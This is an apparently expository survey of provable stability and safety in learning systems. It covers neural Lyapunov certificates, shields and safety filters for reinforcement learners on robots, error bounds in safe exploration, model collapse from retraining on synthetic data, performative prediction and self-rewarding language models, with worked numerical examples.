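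Long and colleagues applied the idea to controllers trained with other researchers' reinforcement-learning algorithms, using $M = 15$ for the weak-motor pendulum and 20 for the cart with a pole. The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart, but testing a sample of states does not prove that the controllers are stable. When they trained the controller and $V$ together, they could verify the result formally. Using three steps instead of one raised the certified volume from 43 to 90 for the pendulum and from 103 to 114 for the planar quadrotor.

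The proofs take longer because the solver has to bound several future states at once. The certified region is also no longer an invariant set. The machine may leave it for a few steps before returning, so an engineer can't use the region to keep the machine away from a wall just outside it.

Another approach leaves the solver less to check. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, define $V$ as half the squared distance between a network's output at $x$ and its output at the target. Their network cannot map two different states to the same output, so $V$ is positive away from the target, and only its decrease needs a proof. After training, they check one ring after another outside the training region until a ring fails. For the pendulum, this enlarged the certified area from 132 to 821 on average,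 and the whole process took about four minutes. On the path-following vehicle, however, a plain quadratic $V$ ended up with more than twice the certified area of their best network.

These areas are hard to compare between papers because the motors differ in torque. Ledesma Martin and Pauli used a motor with about eight times the torque needed to hold the rod horizontal. When Li and colleagues reduced their motor's torque from about eight times the amount needed to just above it, their certified volume fell from 2,947 to 1,169.

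Yarbrough and colleagues use the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of states into regions with flat sides and is linear within each. If $V$ is positive at the corners of such a region, it is positive throughout. The gradient of $V$ is also constant there, so the method only has to bound the machine's equations, which it uses in exact form. One example is a stable system with two state variables and no polynomial Lyapunov function. A first attempt with eight ReLU units divided the area into 16 regions, and the check found violations in ten of them, which then served as training examples. The method lists a network's regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools and has proved stability for systems that leading verifiers could not handle.

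### When the controller or the machine changes

A certificate depends on both the controller and the machine's equations, since both appear in $\dot V$. If a drone picks up a load, or if one training step changes its controller, the old proof no longer applies. The new combination may well be stable, but showing that requires a new proof.

Full checks take too long for a controller that learns continuously. Neural-Fly updates 50 times a second, so it would make 35 updates in the 0.7 seconds that Wei and colleagues need to check the pendulum controller, and about 25,000 in the 8 minutes they need for the planar quadrotor.

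Renewing the certificate after each update would also not be enough. The weight on a spring described earlier has a Lyapunov function at each of its two stiffnesses, yet badly timed switching between them makes it unstable. Successive certificates prove stability only if they are connected, and the simplest way to connect them is to keep the same $V$ and accept a new controller only if $V$ still falls under it.

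A certificate can also have a margin that covers small changes. If the true motion differs from the model by a vector $d$, then $\dot V$ changes by at most $\|\nabla V\|\,\|d\|$. Wei and colleagues limit the slope of $V$. In many of their tests the limit is 1, so a model error of 0.1 can raise $\dot V$ by at most 0.1. They train $V$ to fall by more than the largest error they allow for, and verify that it does. They state that this does not certify an unknown machine, because someone has to supply a proven limit on the error.

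They also describe how to extend the check to a whole range of unknown parameters, such as possible loads. $V$ must then fall for every value in the range. Because the same $V$ works for every value, the parameters may change while the machine runs, provided they stay in the range. This extension usually gives the solver more dimensions to handle. For example, a planar quadrotor with unknown mass and inertia is an eight-dimensional problem instead of a six-dimensional one.

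In these certificates $V$ depends only on the machine's state, whereas the Lyapunov functions of adaptive control contained the unknown true parameters. A monitor can therefore compute $V$ at every step if sensors can measure the state. Under an ordinary one-step certificate, a clear rise in $V$ inside the certified region but outside the excluded ball means that an assumption has failed. Under a multi-step certificate, the monitor has to wait up to $M$ steps to detect a failed assumption.

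### Keeping a certificate valid during adaptation

If $V$ stays the same, a program can enforce its decrease at every moment and let the controller change freely. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, do this for robot arms. An adaptive controller of an established type computes the basic motor torques, and a reinforcement learner adds corrections. A filter, or shield, then changes the combined torque $\tau$ as little as possible so that

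$$\dot V = a + b^\top\tau \le -\alpha V,$$

where $a$ is how fast $V$ would change with no torque, $b$ is the effect of the torques on $V$, and $\alpha$ sets the required speed of decrease. For a single motor with $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $\alpha V = 3$, the torque may be at most −2. If the learner proposes 0, the shield applies −2. If it proposes −5, the shield leaves it alone. The formula is simple enough to evaluate at every step, and it works whatever the learner has become in the meantime.

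Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that $V$ shrinks exponentially if the shield always has a solution and the model of the arm is exact. A solution may not exist where $b$ is zero, because no torque affects $V$ there. They prove that one always exists if $V$ falls fast enough by itself at all such states, but they check this condition only empirically. Near those states, the shield may also require more torque than a motor can deliver, because its formula contains no torque limit. With $b = 0.001$ in the example above, the required torque is −4,000.

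The second condition fails to the extent that the learned model of the arm is wrong. In the guarantee, the model's error is multiplied by the gradient of $V$, which can be as large as 600 by the paper's estimate. A model error of 0.01 could therefore change $\dot V$ by up to 6.

$V$ is also defined so that it grows with the arm's joint angles and estimated parameters, as well as with the tracking errors. It can therefore shrink to zero only if the angles and estimates do too, which is impossible when the arm follows a path that doesn't lead to zero joint angles. As stated, the theorem can't apply to most tracking tasks.

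In experiments on a two-joint arm, tracking error fell by 41% under normal friction and by 24% under strong friction, and most of the gain came from the learned $V$. Training also converged for a seven-joint arm, but starting from an earlier solution caused problems for the learned certificate. This matters for anyone who wants to update a certificate instead of training a new one.

The shield keeps the same $V$ while the controller changes, whereas LILAD (Learning In-Context Lyapunov-stable Adaptive Dynamics), a method from 2025, adapts $V$ to a changed machine. LILAD is trained on many related systems. It can then use a short recording of a new system to produce a model of how that system moves and a matching Lyapunov function, without retraining. At runtime, a correction factor shrinks the model's prediction whenever $V$ would not fall enough. If $V = x^2$ has to drop from 1 to 0.81 and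 the model predicts that $x$ goes from 1 to 1.2, the correction reduces the prediction to 0.9.

The corrected model is provably stable, even for systems unlike those in training. The evidence for its accuracy comes from tests, in which LILAD did better than the methods its developers compared it with. The correction changes only the model's prediction, so if a real machine became unstable and moved from 1 to 1.2, the corrected model would still predict 0.9.

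## A reinforcement learner that explores without leaving a safe region

A stability proof about a model is of little use when the real machine moves differently from the model. A learner can build its model from the machine's own data, but it then has to collect those data without breaking the machine. This is hardest in reinforcement learning, because the learner finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks its actions) to collect more reward over time.

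Many standard algorithms take some actions at random. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated cart that learns to swing up a pole and balance it. The random actions help it find better ones, but its performance sometimes gets worse for a while during training.

### Trying only what the machine can recover from

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) counts an action as safe if the machine can still return to its target afterwards. The learner starts with a rough model of the machine, a controller that is stable in a small region around the target, and a Lyapunov function $V$. It then repeats a cycle of modelling, certifying and experimenting.

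The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the next state $\mu$ for any state $x$ and action $u$ and gives the prediction a standard deviation $\sigma$. This deviation is small near earlier measurements and grows with distance from them. The central assumption is that the true next state always lies within $\beta\sigma$ of $\mu$, for a known number $\beta$.

The learner then improves its controller and works out where $V$ is certain to fall under it. It checks a grid of states with spacing $\tau$ and requires at each grid point that

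$$V(\mu) + L_V\,\beta\sigma < V(x) - L\tau.$$

The left side is the highest value $V$ could have after one step, since $V$ changes by at most $L_V$ per unit of distance. The margin $L\tau$ covers the states between grid points. Very close to the target, $V$ is smaller than this margin, so the check can't succeed there and the proof relies on the starting controller. The certified region is the largest level set of $V$ in which every grid point passes the check. If a new controller has a smaller certified region than the old one, the learner can switch back.

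For its next experiment, the learner considers only states in the certified region and actions that are sure to lead back into it. It picks the state-action pair whose outcome is most uncertain, tries it, and adds the result to its data.

Suppose the state is a single number, $V$ is its size $|x|$, and the region certified so far is $|x| \le 2$. At $x = 1$, the model predicts that an untried action leads to 1.5, give or take 0.3. The next state is at most 1.8, so the learner may try it. $V$ rises, but the controller can bring the state back. An action with a predicted outcome of 1.8, give or take 0.3, could end at 2.1, so the learner can't try it until more data narrow the error range.

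The region grows in the same way. At $x = 2.5$, the model might predict that the controller moves the state to 2.3, give or take 0.4. The next state could be 2.7, so $x = 2.5$ is not certified. Once the error is down to 0.1, the worst case is 2.4 and $V$ is sure to fall. If every other state with $2 < |x| \le 2.5$ also passes, the certified region becomes $|x| \le 2.5$.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the certified region always lies inside the true region of attraction and that no experiment takes the machine out of it. They also prove that, after finitely many measurements, the learner can safely experiment at least as widely as one that could predict the next value of $V$ to within a small error throughout the safe set.

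Researchers tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to bring it back upright beyond a certain angle. The rough model had too low a mass and no friction, so the starting controller pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region. After 50 data points, the learner's neural-network controller performed much better and had a larger certified region, and the pendulum had never fallen. The practical version gives up the guarantee about how widely the learner explores but is meant to keep the safety guarantee.

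### What "with high probability" covers

These guarantees hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the designer chooses $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that anything goes wrong during the whole run, however long it lasts. It does not mean a 5% risk at each step. For a Gaussian process, the proof achieves this with

$$\beta_n = B + 4s\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)},$$

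where $s$ is the size of the measurement noise, $\gamma_n$ measures how much $n$ measurements can reveal, and $B$ limits the size and roughness of the error in the rough model.

Higher confidence loosens the bound only slightly, because lowering $\delta$ from 5% to one in a million raises $\ln(1/\delta)$ from 3 to 14, and this term is under a square root. But $\delta$ covers only the chance of unlucky noise. If the true model error exceeds $B$, the theorem doesn't apply, whatever the value of $\delta$.

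In the pendulum test, Berkenkamp and colleagues found the proven value of $\beta$ too cautious and set it to 2. The error bound then holds with high probability at each state, but not at every state at once. If the bound held with 95% probability at each of 100 unrelated states, the chance that it held at all of them would be 0.6%. Neighbouring states are closely related, so the true probability for the pendulum is surely higher, but the theorem does not give it.

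Some guarantees also weaken as the run gets longer. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers learners guided by human judgements instead of a programmed reward. Each update uses up at most half of the safety margin that the learner can be confident of having. The probability that every policy tried over $T$ updates satisfies the constraints is at least $1 - T\delta$. If $\delta$ is one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability is 90% for 1,000 updates and zero for 10,000.

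### Limits on average cost

Much research on safe reinforcement learning aims for a weaker guarantee. The designer assigns a cost to undesirable states and requires that the expected total cost of a run stay below a limit. The usual method adds a penalty for exceeding the limit and adjusts that penalty during learning. As *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) points out, this method ensures safety once the policy has converged but does not guarantee that the policies used during training are safe.

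Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a Lyapunov function to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. Let $d(x)$ be the cost of being in state $x$, $x'$ the next state and $d_0$ the limit. Their function $L$ satisfies

$$d(x) + \mathbb{E}[L(x')] \le L(x), \qquad L(x_0) \le d_0.$$

$L$ is a budget for the cost still to come, rather than a measure of distance from a target. At each step, the current cost plus the expected value of $L$ at the next state must be at most the current value of $L$. Summing over the steps shows that the expected total cost is at most $L(x_0)$, and so at most $d_0$.

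To construct $L$, Chow and colleagues start with a policy that already meets the limit and divide the gap between its expected cost and the limit evenly among the steps of a run. If the expected cost is 1, the limit is 5 and a run takes 40 steps on average, each step gets an extra allowance of 0.1. Any new policy that satisfies the inequality also meets the limit and becomes the starting point for the next update. The proof assumes exact values for the expected costs. In larger problems neural networks estimate these values, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are.

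In a test of the method, a simulated vehicle had to get past obstacles to a destination on a grid of 625 squares. Each obstacle it drove through added 1 to a total, which was limited to 1 or 5. Once the learner had found a policy within the limit, all its later policies stayed within it. The penalty method was more likely to exceed the limit. But the learner started from a random policy, so nothing kept it within the limit during the episodes before it found a safe policy.

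A limit of 5 allows the vehicle to drive through an average of five obstacles per run, so a policy that hits 100 obstacles in one run out of 20 and none in the others meets it exactly. Limiting only the average may be acceptable for fuel or wear, but not for collisions with people.

A cost limit does not imply stability either. Many such limits discount later costs, so the total can stay under the limit while the state grows without bound. Take the system $x' = 2x + u$ from Long and colleagues, with a cost of $x^2 + u^2$ per step and a discount factor of 0.2, so that each step counts a fifth as much as the one before. The controller that minimizes the total discounted cost lets the state grow by 38% per step, yet that total is only 2.24 from $x = 1$, which would satisfy a limit of 3. This is harder with a discount factor closer to 1, but still possible. At 0.9, a state that starts at 1 and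 grows by 2% per step has a total discounted cost of about 16 if each step costs $x^2$.

Stability doesn't rule out forbidden states either, as in the case of the drone that hits a wall before it settles on its path.

### Filtering the learner's actions

A safety filter guards against forbidden states directly. Like the shield that Cirrincione and Fagiolini used for robot arms, it corrects the learner's actions before they reach the machine, but it changes only those that could take the state out of an invariant set. Consider

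$$x' = 1.2x + u + w, \qquad |u| \le 1, \quad |w| \le 0.2,$$

where the learner chooses $u$ and $w$ is an unpredictable push. Without control, the state grows by 20% per step. Suppose the filter has to keep $|x|$ below some limit $c$. At $x = c$, the strongest correction is $u = -1$, and the worst push then takes the state to $1.2c - 0.8$. This is no more than $c$ if $c \le 4$, so $|x| \le 4$ is the largest such set that control can keep invariant. From 4.1, the worst next state is 4.12 even at full power.

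At $x = 3$, the worst next state is $3.8 + u$, which stays within 4 if $u \le 0.2$, so the filter allows any $u$ from −1 to 0.2. If the learner proposes −0.4, the filter passes it on, but it replaces a proposed 0.5 with 0.2. When $|x|$ is below 2.33, every permitted action is safe and the filter does nothing. The filter does not make the system stable, since the state may swing back and forth inside the set forever.

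The largest invariant set was easy to find here because there is only one state variable. For more complex machines, engineers can compute it on a grid, a method called reachability analysis, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Schoellig and colleagues describe two alternatives that avoid this growth.

A barrier function $b$ is zero on the edge of a safe set and positive inside it, such as $b(x) = 4 - |x|$. The filter limits how fast $b$ can fall, for example by letting it lose at most half its value in one step. At $x = 3$ the distance to the edge is 1, so the next state may be at most 3.5 and $u$ at most −0.3. The filter is easy to run because it checks only one step ahead, but someone has to find a $b$ for which a permitted action always exists.

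A predictive filter needs only a small safe set and plans a way back to it. In the example, the controller $u = -x$ keeps the state between −1 and 1 once it is there. The backup plan is to apply full power until the state enters this range and then switch to that controller. The filter accepts an action if the backup plan can then bring the state into the range within a fixed number of steps, no matter what pushes occur. A longer plan lets the filter accept more actions but takes more computing while the machine runs.

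| Filter | Condition on the next state | Allowed $u$ at $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest invariant set | within 4 of zero | −1 to 0.2 |
| Barrier function | at least half the distance to the edge remains | −1 to −0.3 |
| Predictive, 10 steps | backup plan reaches the small set in 10 more steps | −1 to about −0.28 |
| Predictive, 20 steps | the same in 20 more steps | −1 to about 0.12 |

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues combined such planning with a learned model. Their method computes proven error limits for whole predicted trajectories and requires each plan to end in a known safe set, so a safe action is always available. They tested it on an inverted pendulum and a cart with a pole.

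### Backup controllers and tests on robots

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a cautious backup policy, which might come from a simulator or old data. Before each action, the system makes a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking that action and then following the backup policy. If this estimate plus the cost so far reaches the limit, the backup policy acts instead. For example, if the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the learner may take an action with an estimate of 3.5 but not one with an estimate of 4.2.

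The learner trains inside its own model of the machine, where an episode ends whenever the backup policy would step in. The learner then receives only the reward that the backup policy is guaranteed to earn, so training favors actions that are both better and safe. The guarantee is again a limit on expected cost, and it assumes that the backup policy meets this limit under every model consistent with the initial knowledge.

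In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a different method to get the same kind of guarantee. They draw many possible models of the machine at random and accept a policy only if it meets the limit in all of them. If at least one sampled model is close enough to the real machine, the policy meets the limit on the real machine too.

The number of samples needed to be sure of this can be very large. For each of $k$ state variables, the chance that a random model is close enough is at least $e^{-(B^2/2 + \phi)}$, where $B$ again limits the error of the initial model and $\phi$ depends on the required accuracy. With four state variables, $B = 2$ and $\phi = 1$, 95% confidence takes about 490,000 models, and raising $B$ to 3 increases that to 11 billion. Vignola and colleagues observe that far fewer are enough in practice, but that observation is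 the only support for using fewer.

Both 2026 teams also tested their methods on real robots and report that the robots learned safely. It is harder to establish how often robots across the field violate their constraints while learning. In their October 2026 review, Schoellig and colleagues give no violation counts for hardware, and they call for benchmarks that measure safety and robustness as well as task performance. Even if 100 independent runs produced no violations, the true violation rate could still be 3%.

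The review's own examples are simulations. In one, a barrier filter kept the learning cart between −1 and 2.4 throughout training, and the cart learned its task in fewer attempts than it did without the filter. In another, a car with a learned model of the terrain had to obey a speed limit. It broke the limit when it planned with no margin for model error. With a margin of two standard deviations, it stayed within the limit but performed worse, and more data then recovered part of the lost performance.

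### Where the error bound comes from

All these methods need a limit on how wrong the model can be, and critics can fairly question whether that limit is guaranteed. Schoellig and colleagues show that a Gaussian process with badly chosen settings can be both confident and wrong. The learner's safety calculations would then be correct for its model but not for the real machine.

Vignola and colleagues reply that every method needs such an assumption, because without prior knowledge no policy, including the first, is known to be safe. They are right, but this only shows that every method has this weakness. A more useful question is whether anyone would notice a wrong bound in time.

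After each step, the filter in the example can compute the push $w$ as $x' - 1.2x - u$, and a result above 0.2 disproves the assumption that pushes never exceed 0.2. But this warning can come too late. For pushes of up to $p$, the largest set that control can keep invariant is $|x| \le 5(1-p)$. If pushes can reach 0.3, this set ends at 3.5, and the filter may already have let the learner go to 3.8. From there, repeated outward pushes of 0.3 would move the state further and further out, whatever the controller did.

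Berkenkamp and colleagues also assume that the machine always follows the same unknown equation, so their learner only tightens its error bounds and never discards them. If a bearing wears out, the learner keeps using bounds from the first week even though the machine has changed. Schoellig and colleagues list keeping uncertainty estimates reliable under continual updates as an open problem.

### Caution and scale

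A designer can protect against wrong bounds by choosing wide ones, but wider bounds quickly shrink the safe set. If the filter has to allow for pushes of up to 0.5, the safe set is only $|x| \le 2.5$, and at 1 nothing is left. Vignola and colleagues criticize earlier methods for being too cautious in this way. The usual remedy is to collect data, which narrow the bounds as learning proceeds. But data reduce only the uncertainty that comes from ignorance, and the filter must still allow for real disturbances such as gusts of wind.

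Some of the caution comes from the checking method, not the machine. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained two controllers for a simulated vehicle that behaved almost identically. A fast checker gave tight bounds on the movements of one but much looser bounds for the other, because only the first had been trained to keep those bounds small. Loose bounds can overlap an obstacle that the vehicle would never touch, and then the checker can't prove that the vehicle is safe. A designer can therefore reduce this caution without learning more about the machine.

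Scale is the harder problem. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that their grid becomes impractical with many state variables, much as it does for neural certificates. They reply that the check can be slow, since a certified controller can run for as long as necessary while the next one is being prepared. This works as long as the machine itself stays the same. Wendl and colleagues also object that the method relies on someone resetting the machine by hand at every time step.

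Gaussian processes also become slow as data accumulate. The time to fit one grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes 1,000 times as long. For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and use the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. This scales well, but the paper's safety theorem is about Gaussian processes, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same errors.

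### What the filter needs to know

The proof for the filter example uses the machine's equation, the limit on the pushes and the set $|x| \le 4$, but not the learner. As with the shield for robot arms, the learner can therefore change freely or even be replaced with a different program. SafeAdapt, a later method, instead confines the updates to a certified region of weights.

But the filter has to measure the current state and predict the next one well enough to reject a bad action before the machine carries it out. If the sensor in the example can be off by 0.1, a reading of 3 may mean the true value is 3.1, and the highest permitted action drops from 0.2 to 0.08.

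Finally, someone has to describe the unsafe states in terms of those measurements. This is simple for a speed limit or the position of a wall. Schoellig and colleagues report that researchers are now extending filters to common-sense rules for robots in everyday settings. A household robot might have to avoid holding a full cup over a laptop. The filter then depends on software that recognizes cups and laptops in camera images, and if that software mistakes the laptop for a tray, the filter will allow the action.

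## Models retrained on their own output

A safety filter can stop a bad action before the motors carry it out. Generative models, which learn from examples to produce new text or images, affect later versions of themselves more slowly. People publish the output, some of it ends up in the training data for the next version, and that version learns its predecessor's mistakes.

Each round of this loop applies a retraining map $G$ to the parameters $\theta_t$ of version $t$ to produce those of the next version, $\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t)$. A fixed point of $G$ is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, so it is an equilibrium of the loop. The loop may or may not return to this equilibrium after a disturbance, and the model there may be good or bad.

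### A mean re-estimated each round

A model that generates numbers with a known standard deviation $s$ around a learned mean will drift if it is repeatedly retrained on its own output. In each round, the new version draws $n$ samples from the previous one and uses their average as its mean. This adds an independent random error with variance $s^2/n$ to the error from earlier rounds, so after 100 rounds the total error has variance $100\,s^2/n$. If the numbers are people's heights, with $s = 10$ cm and $n = 100$, the typical error grows from 1 cm after the first round to 10 cm after 100 rounds. Nothing pulls the mean back to its original value, because retraining without sampling noise would leave any mean unchanged.

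Now suppose each round gives 10% weight to the real mean, which the trainer knows exactly. The variance $v$ then follows

$$v_{t+1} = 0.81\,\big(v_t + s^2/n\big),$$

and settles at $0.81/0.19 \approx 4.3$ times $s^2/n$, a typical error of about 2 cm. As with the learner that followed a moving target, each round removes a tenth of the gap and new errors keep it from closing. The limit applies to the average squared error, so a single round can still do worse.

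The model fails differently if it also learns its spread from its own samples. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) prove that the expected spread then shrinks to zero, so the model ends up producing a single value. With 100 samples per round, the spread shrinks by only about 0.25% each round, but after 1,000 rounds 8% of the original spread is left.

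### How much real data is enough

The main theorem of Bertrand and colleagues covers far more general models. The trainer keeps all the real data, adds $\lambda$ synthetic examples from the latest model for each real one, and fine-tunes on the mixture:

$$G(\theta) = \arg\max_{\theta'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log p_{\theta'}(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_{\theta'}(x)\big].$$

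Here $p_{\theta'}(x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta'$ assigns to example $x$, and the maximum is the local one nearest to $\theta$.

Let $\theta^*$ be the best fit to the real data that this type of model allows. By definition, $\theta^*$ maximizes the first term. It also maximizes the second when $\theta = \theta^*$, because no model gives samples from $\theta^*$ a higher average log-probability than $\theta^*$ itself. So $\theta^*$ is a fixed point for every $\lambda$.

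Whether the loop returns to $\theta^*$ depends on three further numbers. Let $\alpha$ be the curvature of the fit at $\theta^*$, meaning how sharply it worsens as the parameters move away, $\varepsilon$ the distance between the best model's output and the real data, and $L$ a limit on how much the curvature differs between data points. If $\lambda(1 + L\varepsilon/\alpha) < 1/2$, then near $\theta^*$ one round multiplies the error by at most

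$$\rho = \frac{\lambda(\alpha + L\varepsilon)}{\alpha - \lambda(\alpha + L\varepsilon)} < 1.$$

If the model can match the real data perfectly, $\varepsilon$ is zero and $\rho = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$. With one synthetic example for every four real ones, the error then falls to a third of its previous value each round. The condition holds up to one synthetic example for every two real ones. A model that matches the real data less closely needs a larger share of it.

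The theorem assumes unlimited data and a first model already close to $\theta^*$, without giving a number for how close. A second theorem covers finite samples, where the final error is at most about $1/(1-\rho)$ times the sampling error of one round, or 1.5 times if $\rho$ is a third. This bound also grows slowly with the number of rounds $t$, roughly as $\sqrt{\log t}$, because each round adds another chance of an unlucky sample.

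Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with 10% weight on the real mean, $\lambda$ is 9, far above the limit of 1/2, but the loop still settles.

In experiments on two sets of small images, models that trained only on their own output always degraded. When Bertrand and colleagues also kept the real images and varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, a leading image generator stayed stable throughout on 50,000 everyday pictures, but on 70,000 faces it stayed stable only while $\lambda$ was below 0.5. The match with the theorem's 1/2 may be a coincidence, since $\alpha$, $\varepsilon$ and $L$ are unknown for these networks.

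A company that stores its original data can enforce a limit on $\lambda$. When it trains on text from the web, it may not even know $\lambda$, because nothing reliably marks which pages a model wrote.

### When old data stay in the training set

Researchers call the degradation of models that train on model output "model collapse", but they disagree on how to define it. *Context Collapse* (2026) refers to eight definitions, which range from any increase in error to the loss of rare cases. Some of the dispute about how serious collapse is comes from these different definitions.

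How much models degrade when retrained on their own output depends largely on whether the old data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on simple children's stories, with each model writing new stories for the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, test error rose from round to round. When the new stories were added to the old ones, test error stayed level or fell. A model that generated molecule shapes behaved much the same way. For a model that generated faces, keeping the old data only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared.

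The mean example shows why keeping earlier data helps. In round $t$, the newest batch makes up $1/t$ of the accumulated data, so its noise adds $s^2/(nt^2)$ to the variance. These additions total less than $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.64$ times $s^2/n$, however many rounds follow. The table gives the variance after 100 rounds in units of $s^2/n$, with a first batch of real data in every case.

| What each round learns from | Variance |
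|---|---|
| $n$ samples from the latest model | 100 |
| $tn$ samples from the latest model in round $t$ | 5.2 |
| $n$ samples from the latest model, with 10% weight on the exact real mean | 4.3 |
| all data so far, new batches fully synthetic | 1.6 |
| the first batch only | 1 |
| all data so far, new batches 90% synthetic | 0.78 |
| all data so far, new batches half synthetic | 0.06 |
| all data so far, new batches fully real | 0.01 |

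Larger synthetic batches alone can keep the variance bounded only if they grow faster than in the second row. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives the required growth rates for other kinds of estimates. Dey and Donoho (2024) show in *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* that the limit of 1.64 holds for a large family of standard statistical models when samples are large.

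In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) give the exact formula for accumulating data. They point out that a learner whose new data are all synthetic would do better to stop after the first batch. Accumulation keeps the error bounded in that case, but after 99 rounds of retraining the model is slightly worse than it was after the first batch.

For complicated models, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove in *When Models Don't Collapse* that if the probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters and the data distinguish nearby parameters, the error stays within a constant times $1/\sqrt n$, even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. The batch size needs to grow only slowly with the number of rounds. They also construct models that violate these assumptions, and for some of these the first version is excellent but the second can already be badly wrong, even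 with all the real data still in the training set.

Amin and colleagues study a classifier that learns the cutoff between two classes. Its previous version supplies a fraction $\alpha$ of the new labels, and the rest are true. Wherever the previous version is wrong, a fraction $\alpha$ of the new labels repeat its error. If $\alpha$ is above one half, false labels outnumber true ones in those places, and a learner that fits as many labels as possible can stop improving. Other algorithms reach the right answer for any $\alpha$ below 1, but the proof does not account for how much computation they need.

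All these results concern a model's own sampling errors, but synthetic data from a source with a fixed bias cause a different problem. If a share $p$ of the data has a mean that is off by $b$, the estimate is off by $pb$ no matter how much data the trainer adds. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that linear models trained by gradient descent also have this kind of error floor, and that a two-stage training schedule removes it.

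### When predictions change the people they describe

A model can also shape its future data without generating any. If a bank's model predicts that a customer is likely to default, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative. Each model $\theta$ leads to its own data distribution $D(\theta)$, and retraining picks the model with the lowest loss on the previous model's distribution. A model that retraining leaves unchanged is called performatively stable.

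Suppose that 5% of customers would default anyway, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate. A prediction of 5% produces a default rate of 7.5%. The bank retrains and predicts 7.5%, which produces 8.75%. With further retraining, the rate approaches 10%. At 10%, the prediction is correct and retraining changes nothing, but half of the defaults happen because of the prediction.

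The general theorem has the same form. Let $\varepsilon$ now be how far the data shift per unit of change in the parameters, $\beta$ how strongly the slope of the loss responds to changes in the data, and $\gamma$ the curvature of the loss. Retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is below 1 (it is 0.5 in the bank example), repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Bertrand and colleagues' theorem applies only when retraining starts near the optimum, but its assumptions need to hold only in that region.

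The condition fails when outcomes jump at a cutoff in the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. With each retraining, the model's prediction switches between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists. A school creates this kind of jump when it offers help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level.

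*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the condition by letting the system choose at random among its past models. It proves that if the learner's average regret goes to zero, this mixture becomes stable however people respond. In the cutoff example, a learner that predicts the average of all past outcomes stays near one half. Its models fall on either side of the cutoff about equally often, so outcomes of 0 and 1 are about equally common, and no single prediction would have done better on those outcomes.

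A model is stable under retraining if no other model does better on the outcomes that followed its deployment. This is a weak standard, because a different model would have produced different outcomes. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that the stable model can be the worst one available. A version of their example with simple numbers has one parameter $\theta$, people who respond with $z = 0.75\,\theta$, and a loss of $\theta^2/2 - \theta z$. Retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75 each round, so $\theta$ converges steadily to zero and the loop is stable by any of the usual tests. But the loss at zero is zero, and deploying any other $\theta$ gives a lower loss of $-\theta^2/4$.

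### Language models that grade themselves

In self-rewarding training, a language model writes answers, scores them itself, and is then trained to produce more of the high-scoring ones. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of this loop converges. In this version, an answer's score is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it, and a penalty discourages large changes in one round. The proof tracks the average of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the model's most likely answer. This average is 1 for a model that is completely certain and large for one that spreads its probability over many answers.

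A single round can fail if the number starts large compared with the sample size. Over many rounds, the influence of a poor start fades exponentially, and the remaining error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The proof assumes that the most likely answer always leads the second most likely by a fixed margin.

The loop converges to certainty in whichever answer the model first rated most likely. If the penalty has weight 1, the exact update squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives 60% to a wrong answer and 40% to the right one. The wrong answer rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. A right answer that started at 60% would rise in the same way. The training therefore helps on questions where the model's most likely answer is usually correct, and makes the model more confidently wrong on the others.

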